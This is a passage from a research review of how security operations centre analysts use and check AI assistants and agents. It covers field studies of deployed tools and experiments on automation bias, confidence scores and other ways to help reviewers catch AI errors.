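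Palmieri and colleagues describe the project as a design in which a person confirms or overrides an agent's decision at checkpoints before the work continues. They add that nobody has tested whether analysts catch errors at these checkpoints. The students carried out the investigations themselves with help from AI, so they could check its output as they worked instead of waiting for a chain of agents to pause for approval.

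The project studied needs and design ideas. Its research questions covered how to expand such clinics, what difficulties students face and how AI could help, but not how often the students noticed an AI error. The models also date from before 2025. The results are useful for identifying problems a team may run into, but they give no estimate of how reliable the team's reports would be.

### Oversight that researchers propose but seldom test

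The survey covers nine areas of application, from collecting data to supporting criminal investigations. Palmieri and colleagues report that researchers had proposed human oversight in five of them but had hardly tested it in any. There were no proposals for human oversight of fact extraction from text, social media analysis or monitoring of the dark web (sites that people can reach only with special software). No study in any of the nine areas had tested whether oversight works against deliberately false material.

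The count is approximate. The survey's table marks three areas as having a full proposal and three as having a partial one, which does not quite match the total of five. One person selected and classified the studies, and some choices are questionable. For example, one paper listed under data collection is about identifying which language model wrote a text. These problems cast more doubt on the number of proposals than on the finding that there were almost no tests.

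The survey's lead author, Eduardo Palmieri, and two of his co-authors also built one of the four systems it examines in detail, the agent that uses Shodan, Censys and VirusTotal. The survey calls this agent the most complete demonstration of an OSINT agent in the literature, but criticises the work for not disclosing the test tasks, using only genuine inputs and not testing human oversight. Readers have more reason to doubt the praise than the criticism, because three of the survey's authors were assessing their own work.

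A reviewer also needs to know what mistakes language models make. The survey cites a study by Srikanth and colleagues in which ten security professionals had a median score of 4 out of 5 for experience in threat intelligence but only 2 out of 5 for familiarity with language models. Someone with that background may be good at judging whether an attack is plausible but not know that a model can cite a real page for a claim the page does not contain.

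Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI collect and sort material while analysts verify it and take responsibility for the report. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the literature and that nobody has directly tested the arrangement.

### What a trustworthy report must show

The US intelligence community sets standards for its analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, known as ICD 203. The directive is for government analysts, but a company can apply the same standards to its own threat reports. Three of them are especially relevant to reports written by AI:

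- The report must describe the quality and credibility of its sources.
- It must state how uncertain its main judgements are and explain why.
- It must keep the underlying information separate from the analyst's assumptions and judgements.

A link after each sentence does not meet these standards. Suppose an agent writes that "APT41, a Russian group, attacked the university" and cites the blog post about Moscow. The reader cannot tell who wrote the post, how certain the claim is, or which part of the sentence comes from evidence. A report that followed the standards might set out the same case like this:

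- **Sources:** A security company with a record of research on APT41 has linked one server to the group. An anonymous blog post places the group in Moscow, but it gives no evidence and contradicts established reporting.
- **Evidence:** The university's logs show a connection to the server on the day of the attack.
- **Assumption:** APT41 still controlled the server on that day.
- **Judgement:** APT41 may have been responsible. Confidence is low because another group could have taken over the server.

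The description of the blog post gives a reviewer a reason to doubt the claim about Moscow, which a link alone would not. Separating evidence from judgement helps the reviewer catch invented claims, because it shows which statements must have a source and the reviewer can look each one up. It also shows what the conclusion depends on. If the reviewer finds that APT41 had given up the server before the attack, little of the case against the group remains, even though every cited fact is still correct.

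An agent can fill in these headings without doing the work behind them. It might call a source credible because the page looks professional, or state a confidence level that means very little, as the models in Qian's tests did. Software can check that a report has a section on sources, but a reviewer still has to examine the sources behind any judgement that someone will act on.

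## What analysts do with AI assistants in working SOCs

Reviewers need time to trace a claim to its source. Researchers have studied how analysts work with AI on ordinary shifts by reading the questions analysts sent to a language model, working alongside analysts who used an agent, and interviewing staff from 17 organisations.

### Ten months of questions to GPT-4

Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems around the clock, could query GPT-4 through a web page. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq et al., 2025) analyzes the 3,090 queries that received a meaningful answer. All 45 analysts were volunteers, and 24 were in tier 1. GPT-4 could not search the internet or eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data. Analysts therefore had to find evidence themselves and decide whether to ask GPT-4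 about it.

Three researchers labelled each query by its task. These were the most common:

- Commands (31% of queries): analysts pasted in a command and asked what it did.
- Text (22%): they asked for better wording in incident descriptions, alerts and emails.
- Code (11%): they asked about scripts and regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

In about seven out of ten exchanges, analysts asked a single question with no follow-up. These roughly 1,280 questions made up 41% of the queries. The remaining queries formed 532 conversations, three-quarters of them only two or three queries long. In the most common pattern, found in 16% of conversations, an analyst asked two questions in a row about commands. Repeated edits to a text came next, at 11%.

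Use also varied widely between analysts. One analyst sent about 600 queries, ten used GPT-4 moderately, and the other 34 used it little. The two most common tasks remained in the same order when the researchers left out the ten heaviest users. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024, mainly because of 11 active analysts.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. The wording of the queries supports this. Analysts asked what something did (21%), asked for edits to a text (16%), or wanted a definition (15%) or an explanation (14%). None of these is a request for a verdict, so such requests made up at most a third of the total, and probably much less, because the remaining third also included requests to write or correct code. CSIRO, Australia's science agency,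 also says in its statement on the research, *AI cybersecurity study*, that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions.

The conditions of the trial may explain part of that preference. GPT-4 could not see the logs or any confidential data, which made it a poor source of verdicts. Analysts could also get an opinion without asking for one, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, such as an attempt to log in without a password, and suggested what to do next.

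The researchers analysed the questions but did not systematically assess the answers, so their data cannot show how often GPT-4 was wrong or whether analysts checked its answers. CSIRO plans a follow-up that will use two years of data to compare the logs with analysts' own accounts. The trial also predates agents that gather evidence themselves, which was the part of the work these analysts still did by hand.

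### An agent in a university SOC

The Companion, the university assistant that Banstola and colleagues built, collects evidence. The two researchers who worked shifts as tier 1 analysts first used it on their own tickets. In the last four months of the fieldwork, they offered it to experienced colleagues, who were free to ignore it. It ran on a small computer inside the SOC, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those. The researchers compared each of the Companion's drafts with the report the analyst filed.

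Analysts put only three tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks. Its drafts described the results of each lookup in words, and analysts would not accept them even when they were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which cancelled out any time saved.

Analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers added a program that takes a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The screenshots helped because the language model could write only text, so it could invent a lookup result but not a picture of the reputation service's page. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the tickets handled after the change. By the last four weeks of the study, they were using the Companion for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. However, the study had only three tickets from before the change, so it cannot separate the effect of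 the screenshots from that of growing familiarity.

A screenshot proves what a page showed, but the analyst still has to judge whether the page is relevant to the case. In one case, an alert fired because a Windows machine contacted a service that reports a computer's public IP address. The ticket included the hash of a malicious file as background, to explain why such contact can be suspicious. The Companion looked up the hash and wrote as though the file had been on the machine. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine but would not have exposed the mistake. The analyst noticed that nothing connected the file to the machine and closed the ticket as benign.

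### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts used all of the draft's text in 35 tickets and part of it in 63, and wrote their own report in the other 10. The Companion's evidence was thus useful to them in 91% of cases, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. In 34 tickets, they deleted the action it proposed and recommended none.

The published counts are detailed enough to work out how every verdict changed:

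| Companion's draft | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made 34 verdicts less serious and only 2 more serious, often with good reason. Of the 26 drafts labelled uncertain that they closed as benign, 15 concerned default tunnel domains that students commonly use. In four of the seven cases that the Companion labelled malicious and the analyst labelled benign, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. Banstola and colleagues regard six of the seven as judgement calls.

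The first row of the table is more worrying. If the Companion had overlooked an attack, it would most likely have drafted a benign verdict, and analysts changed none of the 38 benign verdicts it drafted. All 38 may have been correct, but the table would look the same if analysts had approved them without checking. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study does not show whether the Companion or the analysts missed an attack.

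The logs partly show how analysts checked the drafts. In 51 tickets they added at least one screenshot of their own, and in 12 they supplied details about a device, a user or the traffic that the Companion's tools had failed to find. They sent the Companion another message after the opening request in only 17 tickets, most often to ask for the raw evidence or a different format. Analysts may also have read the evidence carefully without leaving any trace in the logs.

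### How trust grew

Analysts could rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. The researchers measured the effect by scoring how closely the wording of each draft matched the final report. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it describes the same incident. Median similarity was 98.2% for tickets run under an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% for tickets run under the original instructions.

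Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts trust a system more when they can shape it. But analysts who already liked the Companion may have been more likely to write instructions. A draft in an analyst's preferred style is also easier to accept, whether or not it is correct.

The three main users said that the Companion saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%. The evidence for that is rough:

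| Analyst | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate for working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine case, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the work involved. They also include the Companion's search time, so A3 typically spent well under 7.6 minutes reading and checking a draft.

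By the end, A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease concern about overtrust, since analysts were suspicious at first, changed verdicts and caught several errors. They also note that the Companion was an unofficial tool that analysts used at their own risk, and that people may become less careful once managers approve it. The SOC's managers had given access only to more experienced analysts so that errors were less likely to go unnoticed. A SOC that gives such a tool to everyone should not expect the same level of care.

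### From scepticism to use in a company SOC

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate deployment, although the two research teams share members. Two doctoral students worked remotely with a multinational company's SOC for six months in 2025. With 18 participants, they developed three tools. One drafted explanations of what caused an incident, another wrote SIEM searches, and the third looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the security software.

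At first, the search tool filled its searches with generic or invented values, because it had learned mainly from examples on a vendor's website and could not read the alert in question. After the researchers added a separate box for log data and the SOC's director instructed analysts to contribute searches from their own work, analysts used the tool more often. The tool for finding silent machines made less progress because the company never approved a plan to let the model query internal systems by itself.

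According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' output as a hypothesis. They asked whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking it took longer than the time the tool saved. These are sensible questions for deciding whether a tool is worth using, but a tool can give consistent results that are wrong. The study provides evidence about adoption, but the researchers did not count errors or compare the tools' answers with correct ones, so it doesn't show how accurate the tools were.

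### What 25 practitioners would delegate

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. All had used language models before. Each listed possible uses, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it.

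The researchers sorted the answers into 15 uses in six categories. The main ones were:

| Category | Main uses | Practitioners' views |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing scripts and detection rules | Saves time, but rules need knowledge of the customer's systems |
| Detection | Finding unusual activity or phishing | Low feasibility for unusual activity, more promise for phishing |
| Analysis | Triage, malware analysis, SIEM searches | Most wanted assistance, not automation |
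| Response | Planning, taking action, writing reports | Reports widely accepted, automatic action disputed |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | Useful, but a modest benefit |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat intelligence, explaining logs, training staff | Widely valued |

Participants were most positive about summaries and incident reports, which need good writing and take a lot of time. One engineer's SOC was testing automated report text at the time of the interview and later put it into production. Most participants rejected language models for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Several said the models lacked knowledge of the organisation. In one SOC, a model kept flagging the regular backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

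Many of these views are predictions. Thurner and colleagues marked whether participants had tried a use or only imagined it, but they counted a use as tried if even one person had experience with it. Models also improved considerably over the 16 months of interviews, so some complaints about their ability may be out of date. The lack of local knowledge is likely to last longer, because a better model still lacks information that nobody has given it, such as a backup schedule.

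Only a minority would trust a model to make decisions by itself. Thurner and colleagues do not say who they were, but report two arguments for automatic responses. One analyst, A1, said that acting too late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The chief information security officers argued that there are far too many alerts for people to handle. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the response to impossible-travel alerts, the kind in CORTEX's London and New York example.

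A1's argument works for actions that are easy to reverse. It is weaker for cutting off an important server, which another participant gave as an example of a mistake that would disrupt the business. It also doesn't support letting a model close alerts by itself, because if the model dismisses a real attack, the attacker can do damage that nobody can undo the next day. SOCs need some automation to handle the volume of alerts, but that doesn't show that a language model's decisions are good enough to provide it.

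### Why over-reliance worried them more than hallucination

Interview participants rated five risks: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants feared that an analyst who trusted a wrong answer would let a real attack through. The ranking makes sense, because a hallucination does much less harm if the analyst catches it.

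Participants mostly blamed human factors, including inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager said people might see that the tool works, skip one review because that is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody knowingly handed over. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. The true number may be higher, since people are reluctant to admit this in an interview.

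A majority wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. This protects against missed attacks only if the person keeps checking. If too many warnings turn out to be harmless, analysts have less time for each and more reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Analysts closed 26 of the Companion's 40 uncertain verdicts as benign, which shows how this might start.

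Participants favored other safeguards more often than they used them. Nearly all suggested retrieval-augmented generation to reduce hallucinations, but only one reported using it. Many wanted models to give reasons and sources, but one engineer warned that a model can produce convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

### New tasks for the analyst

Analysts at eSentire gathered the evidence themselves and asked GPT-4 to explain parts of it, whereas the Companion's users were given the evidence and had to judge whether it supported the verdict. Slack describes a similar change for its on-call engineers. A2 said the Companion left more time to investigate a ticket in depth, but analysts asked it few follow-up questions, which suggests they seldom used the Companion itself to do so.

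Analysts also have to supply information the agent cannot look up. At the university, one analyst told the Companion that addresses ending in the university's own domain were not malicious. Analysts have to repeat such facts in each new case, so some put their routines into the Companion's standing instructions, and the company's analysts added their searches to a shared collection. Estimates of savings per ticket leave out the time this work takes. The company's analysts were slow to provide examples because they were already busy.

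Someone also has to maintain the instructions that analysts give agents. An analyst who tells an agent that student tunnels are normal will save colleagues many needless investigations, but the agent may then overlook an attacker's tunnel on the same network. Unlike a mistaken correction in a report, which affects one ticket, a mistaken instruction can affect every later ticket of that type.

The analyst remains responsible for the decision, at least formally. University analysts file the closing report under their own names, even if the Companion wrote all of it. In the interviews, one security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake, and said that customers hit by ransomware would want accountability. Naming the analyst determines who is blamed for an error, but does not give them the time or knowledge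 to find it.

### Whether juniors will learn to review

A reviewer needs to know what a normal investigation looks like, and analysts have usually learned this by doing many of them. *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), from the security professionals' body ISC2, lists alert triage, log analysis and report writing among the tasks that AI tools increasingly perform or speed up. Junior analysts have traditionally done many of these tasks. If agents take them over, new analysts may have to approve kinds of investigation they have never done themselves.

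Some practitioners in the interviews said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought that models help juniors most. Both can be true, because a junior may get the most help from an explanation and also be the least able to tell when it is wrong. One analyst compared the likely loss of skill to people forgetting how to read paper maps, and feared a generation of staff who could not work without AI.

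That is an opinion that none of these field studies tested. Singh and colleagues had many tier 1 analysts in their sample but reported only combined results, which do not show whether juniors used GPT-4 differently. In the ISC2 survey, 856 professionals who use AI answered questions about changes in their work. Their answers record impressions and cannot measure whether recruits are learning less. It may also be too early to see a long-term effect. Slides from the US standards agency NIST (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which only 28% of cybersecurity teams had integrated AI security tools into their operations.

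AI may also help people learn. A new recruit at the company Hahn and colleagues studied began investigations with the root-cause tool to get an idea of how to approach them, and thought it could help train others. Some of the longer conversations at eSentire were about learning, for example how authentication works. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training system had made bringing in new staff much faster, and that it generated fresh test questions so that nobody could memorise the old ones. These accounts come from people who liked the tools, and none shows that the learners could later find an error in an AI's report.

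An engineer in the same interviews liked that juniors could ask an AI knowledge base their questions, because this gave senior staff more time for important work. But when a senior answers a junior's question, they can also notice a misunderstanding and explain why a case that looks harmless is not. A SOC that sends those questions to a model may need to arrange such conversations another way.

One way to protect the practice juniors need is to have them investigate tickets by hand before they get an AI assistant, as happened at the university SOC. Most of its analysts are students in training who stay for one or two years. Those who received the Companion had all worked there for at least six months and knew how to investigate a ticket by hand. Nobody has compared them with analysts who had the Companion from the first day, so the right length of that apprenticeship is unknown. A SOC could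 test whether manual practice helps recruits catch more errors by having them investigate some tickets without AI and then review AI drafts with known errors.

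## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

When the university analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, nobody could tell whether they had checked the verdicts well or missed an attack. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can count how often people accept a wrong answer from the AI and how often they reject a right one. Both counts matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every right answer.

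### Summaries of real incidents

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. The experiments tested whether a language model could write a good summary of an investigation's findings by itself and whether it could help an analyst write one. Analysts write these summaries for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts as the last step of an investigation.

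Banstola and colleagues, who review the study, report that summaries written by the model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Working with the model could save analysts effort and make the summaries easier to read and more consistent.

Analysts who investigated an incident themselves can notice when a summary leaves something out, but someone reading a report by Slack's agents may not know the case well enough to do so. The gains from collaboration are therefore most relevant to SOCs where people still investigate and the model only helps with the writing.

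Better prose may also make a remaining error harder to notice, since professionals tended to believe GPT-2's fake reports when they read smoothly.

Six of the seven authors work at Google, which develops language models and sells security products that use them. This study used working analysts and real incidents, so it is more relevant to SOCs than tests with students or crowdworkers, but a team without a commercial interest should repeat it.

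### Phishing emails and network attacks

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave two security tasks to people who were not professional analysts. Thirty-four participants from a range of backgrounds sorted emails into phishing and legitimate, and 24 people who were studying or researching cybersecurity looked for attacks in tables of network traffic.

Each participant in the phishing task judged six emails, three alone and three with help from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. In the traffic task, each participant judged two samples alone and two with help from GPT-4. Both models date from 2023. In pilot tests, models that agreed too readily had swayed participants, so the researchers instructed the assistants to reach their own conclusions and justify them.

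| Measure | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, precision | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Phishing, recall | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Phishing, F1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network attacks, precision | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Network attacks, recall | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Network attacks, F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On both tasks, people working with a model had a higher F1 score than either people or the model alone. The counts behind these scores are small. The published rates for network attacks are consistent with people catching 24 of 41 attacks alone and 18 of 24 with GPT-4. If they had missed three more with GPT-4, recall would have been 63%, close to the result without help. Everyone also did the traffic task alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers varied the order for phishing, where the gain was smaller.

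The researchers suggest that people missed fewer network attacks because GPT-4 had instructions to treat every event as malicious until proven otherwise. But GPT-4 working alone raised no false alarms and missed half of the attacks, which does not fit this explanation well. People and the model may instead have missed different attacks.

Tariq and colleagues also counted how advice changed people's answers:

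| What the participant did | Phishing | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer when the model was right | 8 | 6 |
| Replaced a right answer with the model's wrong one | 3 | 5 |

The models thus corrected 28 answers and spoiled 8, but that favorable balance depends on how often the model is wrong. The rates for GPT-4's responses in the traffic task are consistent with 27 right, 15 inconclusive and 6 wrong. If the five answers spoiled in that task all came from the six wrong responses, participants rarely resisted when the model was clearly wrong.

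One participant who resisted thought a traffic sample was an attack. GPT-4 called it normal but pointed out some fairly suspicious values, and the participant noticed the conflict and kept their answer. Another participant, judging an email, said the AI had changed their mind "easily" because they were not an expert.

A trained analyst knows more than the participants did, which makes bad advice easier to resist. But the participants had no ticket queue or interruptions, and each used the model on only two or three cases, too few to get into the habit of trusting it. A SOC analyst might therefore accept bad advice more or less often than they did, and the experiment cannot show how often.

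### When rejecting an answer takes effort

A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 participants from Prolific, a website where people do tasks for pay. They checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves, which let them decide where the errors were. Each participant saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong answer.

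Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer, while the rest only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct answers, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent.

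This would still be a bad tradeoff for a SOC, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a needless escalation. An analyst who disagrees with an AI's draft faces similar extra work, because replacing the draft may require a new investigation, while accepting it takes a click.

The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused. They caught about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct answer looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways to calculate certain emissions, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

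Reports on attacks contain similar errors. A wrong digit is like a mistyped file hash, and a figure from the wrong year is like a vulnerability that an article mentions only as background. A broken rule is closer to an attack technique with the right name and number that does not match what the attackers did. Analysts know their field better than crowdworkers know emissions accounting, so they would probably catch more of these errors, but the ones that take understanding to spot are likely to remain the hardest to catch.

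Participants spent about as long on wrong answers (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small and few could win it. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct answers but were more accurate overall.

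More than half of the answers that counted were wrong, and no SOC would keep a tool with that error rate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Analysts with a good tool may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than these crowdworkers did. Time pressure could make this worse. Beck and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's suggestion.

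### What knowledge and training change

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify a military target. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. This design shows both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

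Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. People's answers also depended on the task's difficulty, their general trust in AI and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

A short introduction to AI may therefore not protect a SOC against over-reliance, and could even encourage it. The security professionals in Srikanth's study typically reported little familiarity with language models, so they might be in the range at risk of over-reliance, although the two studies measured knowledge differently.

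In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Training is one possible reason, as West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI. The cadets also expect to use such systems in combat. But fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the comparison group had answered by mid-2023, so the cadets had had two more years of exposure to chatbots. The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests such training could work, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

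The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. The evidence on trained people in real operations comes from accidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

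Trained people can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An analyst under pressure may likewise dismiss a correct warning, as well as accept a wrong verdict, but accidents cannot show how often either happens.

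### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy is to have analysts record their own verdict before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tests several cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people think before accepting an answer, such as by asking them to decide first. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour.

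When the AI was wrong, people using these forcing functions followed it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw its answer with a plain explanation. People without AI did better still on those cases, so the forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. Across all cases, both kinds of AI help improved performance.

Answering before receiving advice also failed to prevent bias in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and in Tariq's, where some people then switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

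Some people do the reverse and cling to a bad answer of their own. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise their answers after seeing advice that they knew to be 85% accurate. One group had a reason to care how they would look to others, even though nothing else depended on it. They followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. The size of the fall makes sense, because the answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time:

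0.045 × (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

An analyst who has already given colleagues a verdict may be similarly reluctant to change it.

Having analysts decide before they see the agent's work would also use up much of the time the agent saves, because they would have to gather the evidence by hand. A faster alternative, which none of these experiments tested, would be to show the agent's evidence but hide its verdict until the analyst had reached their own.

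### Explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check besides the verdict, but in the meal experiment a plain explanation was not enough to stop people from following wrong answers. Llama referred to specific parts of the email in 98% of its responses about phishing, and participants still followed its wrong advice in three cases.

An explanation can help people catch a wrong verdict when the two conflict. GPT-4 judged the traffic sample normal, but its explanation included suspicious values, which gave the participant who rejected the verdict a reason to doubt it. An explanation that supports a wrong verdict gives no such warning. Misleading explanations can also lower people's performance when the AI's suggestions are correct, according to research by Spitzer and colleagues that Beck and colleagues cite.

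### Confidence scores

People are more likely to follow an AI's advice when it sounds certain. In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues classed 49% of Llama's responses as definite, such as "This is a phishing email". In their logistic regression, definite wording had a coefficient of 1.57, so the odds of participants following the advice were about 4.8 times higher when it was definite (*e*^1.57 ≈ 4.8). Someone who followed tentative answers half the time would follow definite ones about 83% of the time.

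This helps when the model is confident and right. But participants gave up correct answers because the model was confidently wrong, and they sometimes ignored its correct answers when these sounded cautious. Tariq and colleagues recommend that models show how likely they are to be right, but did not test this.

Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives reason to doubt that people should see calibrated scores in training. In its experiment, 100 people saw scores from an overly cautious AI, 100 saw the same AI's scores after recalibration, and 100 saw only its yes-or-no predictions. Comparing people's judgements before and after they saw the AI showed that the miscalibrated AI improved their own calibration. This finding is about how well people judge their own uncertainty, which is a different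 skill from spotting an AI's wrong answer.

The models in Qian's tests were confident even when they were wrong, so a SOC would have to check how well confidence scores track accuracy before showing them to analysts.

### Linked evidence

Links and screenshots make a claim quicker to check. Analysts used the Companion more after it added screenshots, but Banstola and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts also caught more errors. The researchers wanted to disturb the SOC as little as possible and did not consider controlled experiments feasible there.

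Beck and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of how far linked evidence can help, because each table appeared on the same screen as the AI's answer, so participants didn't have to click a link or search for a source. They still missed 18% of the misspelled figures, about 23% of the figures from the wrong year or category, and 69% of the figures that broke the rules.

Putting the evidence next to a claim saves reviewers from searching for it, but they still have to understand the evidence and compare it with the claim. In a SOC, that may include knowing whether a log covers the right machine and dates. An interface could help by marking the row that supports a claim, though this would also make it easier to overlook a row that contradicts it.

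### Known errors to keep reviewers alert

A SOC could mix drafts containing deliberate errors with real ones and tell analysts afterwards which errors they missed. This would measure how many errors analysts catch, and it might keep them alert when real errors are rare. None of these studies tested the idea with analysts.

Beck and colleagues came closest to testing this method. The first three answers were all wrong for half of their participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how many errors people caught later. But nobody told the participants which early answers were wrong, so someone who missed them had no reason to become more careful. The method might depend on that feedback.

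Other research suggests that early experience does matter. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues, which found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. They also cite Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. Planted errors could similarly lead analysts to reject good drafts.

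A little arithmetic shows when that would matter. Suppose the AI gives yes-or-no verdicts. Let *p* be the share that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer accepts, and *f* the share of right verdicts that the reviewer rejects. After review, the share of wrong verdicts is:

*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Review reduces the total number of errors only if *f*, the share of right answers that reviewers reject, is less than *p* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong and *m* is the share of those that reviewers miss. If each of the four types of error appeared once in Beck's experiment, participants missed about a third of them, so *m* is about 1/3. More than half of the AI's answers in that experiment were wrong, so review would help even if people rejected most of the right ones. With the same *m* but only 4% of verdicts wrong,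 a reviewer who rejected more than about 3% of the right ones would add more errors than they removed.

This counts all errors equally. A SOC would weigh them differently, but should still measure both kinds when testing a way to make analysts more sceptical.

### What a test with working analysts would need

None of these studies controlled whether the AI was right while professional analysts worked under a realistic load. The Maryland researchers gave professionals a mix of real and fake reports but took away their tools. Kramer's analysts worked only on the summaries of real incidents. Banstola and colleagues observed a real workload but did not control which drafts had errors.

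*Think Before You Accept* (2026) has a design that researchers could adapt. Students received eight AI suggestions about their writing, four sound and four flawed, in mixed order. One group of 65 had to accept or reject each suggestion and write a brief reason. Including equal numbers of good and bad suggestions lets researchers tell whether a remedy helps people distinguish between them or just makes people reject more. The study also shows that an interface fault can spoil a comparison. In another group, students who chose to accept only some suggestions could select just one because of a technical error.

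A test in a SOC would need many more cases. If analysts normally catch 67% of flawed drafts and a remedy raises this to 80%, researchers would need about 180 flawed drafts with the remedy and 180 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If one draft in ten were flawed, to keep the work realistic, analysts would have to review about 1,800 drafts with the remedy and as many without it. The Companion's users handled 108 tickets in three months, so several SOCs would probably have to run the test together.

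## Experiments on whether a critic model catches another model's errors

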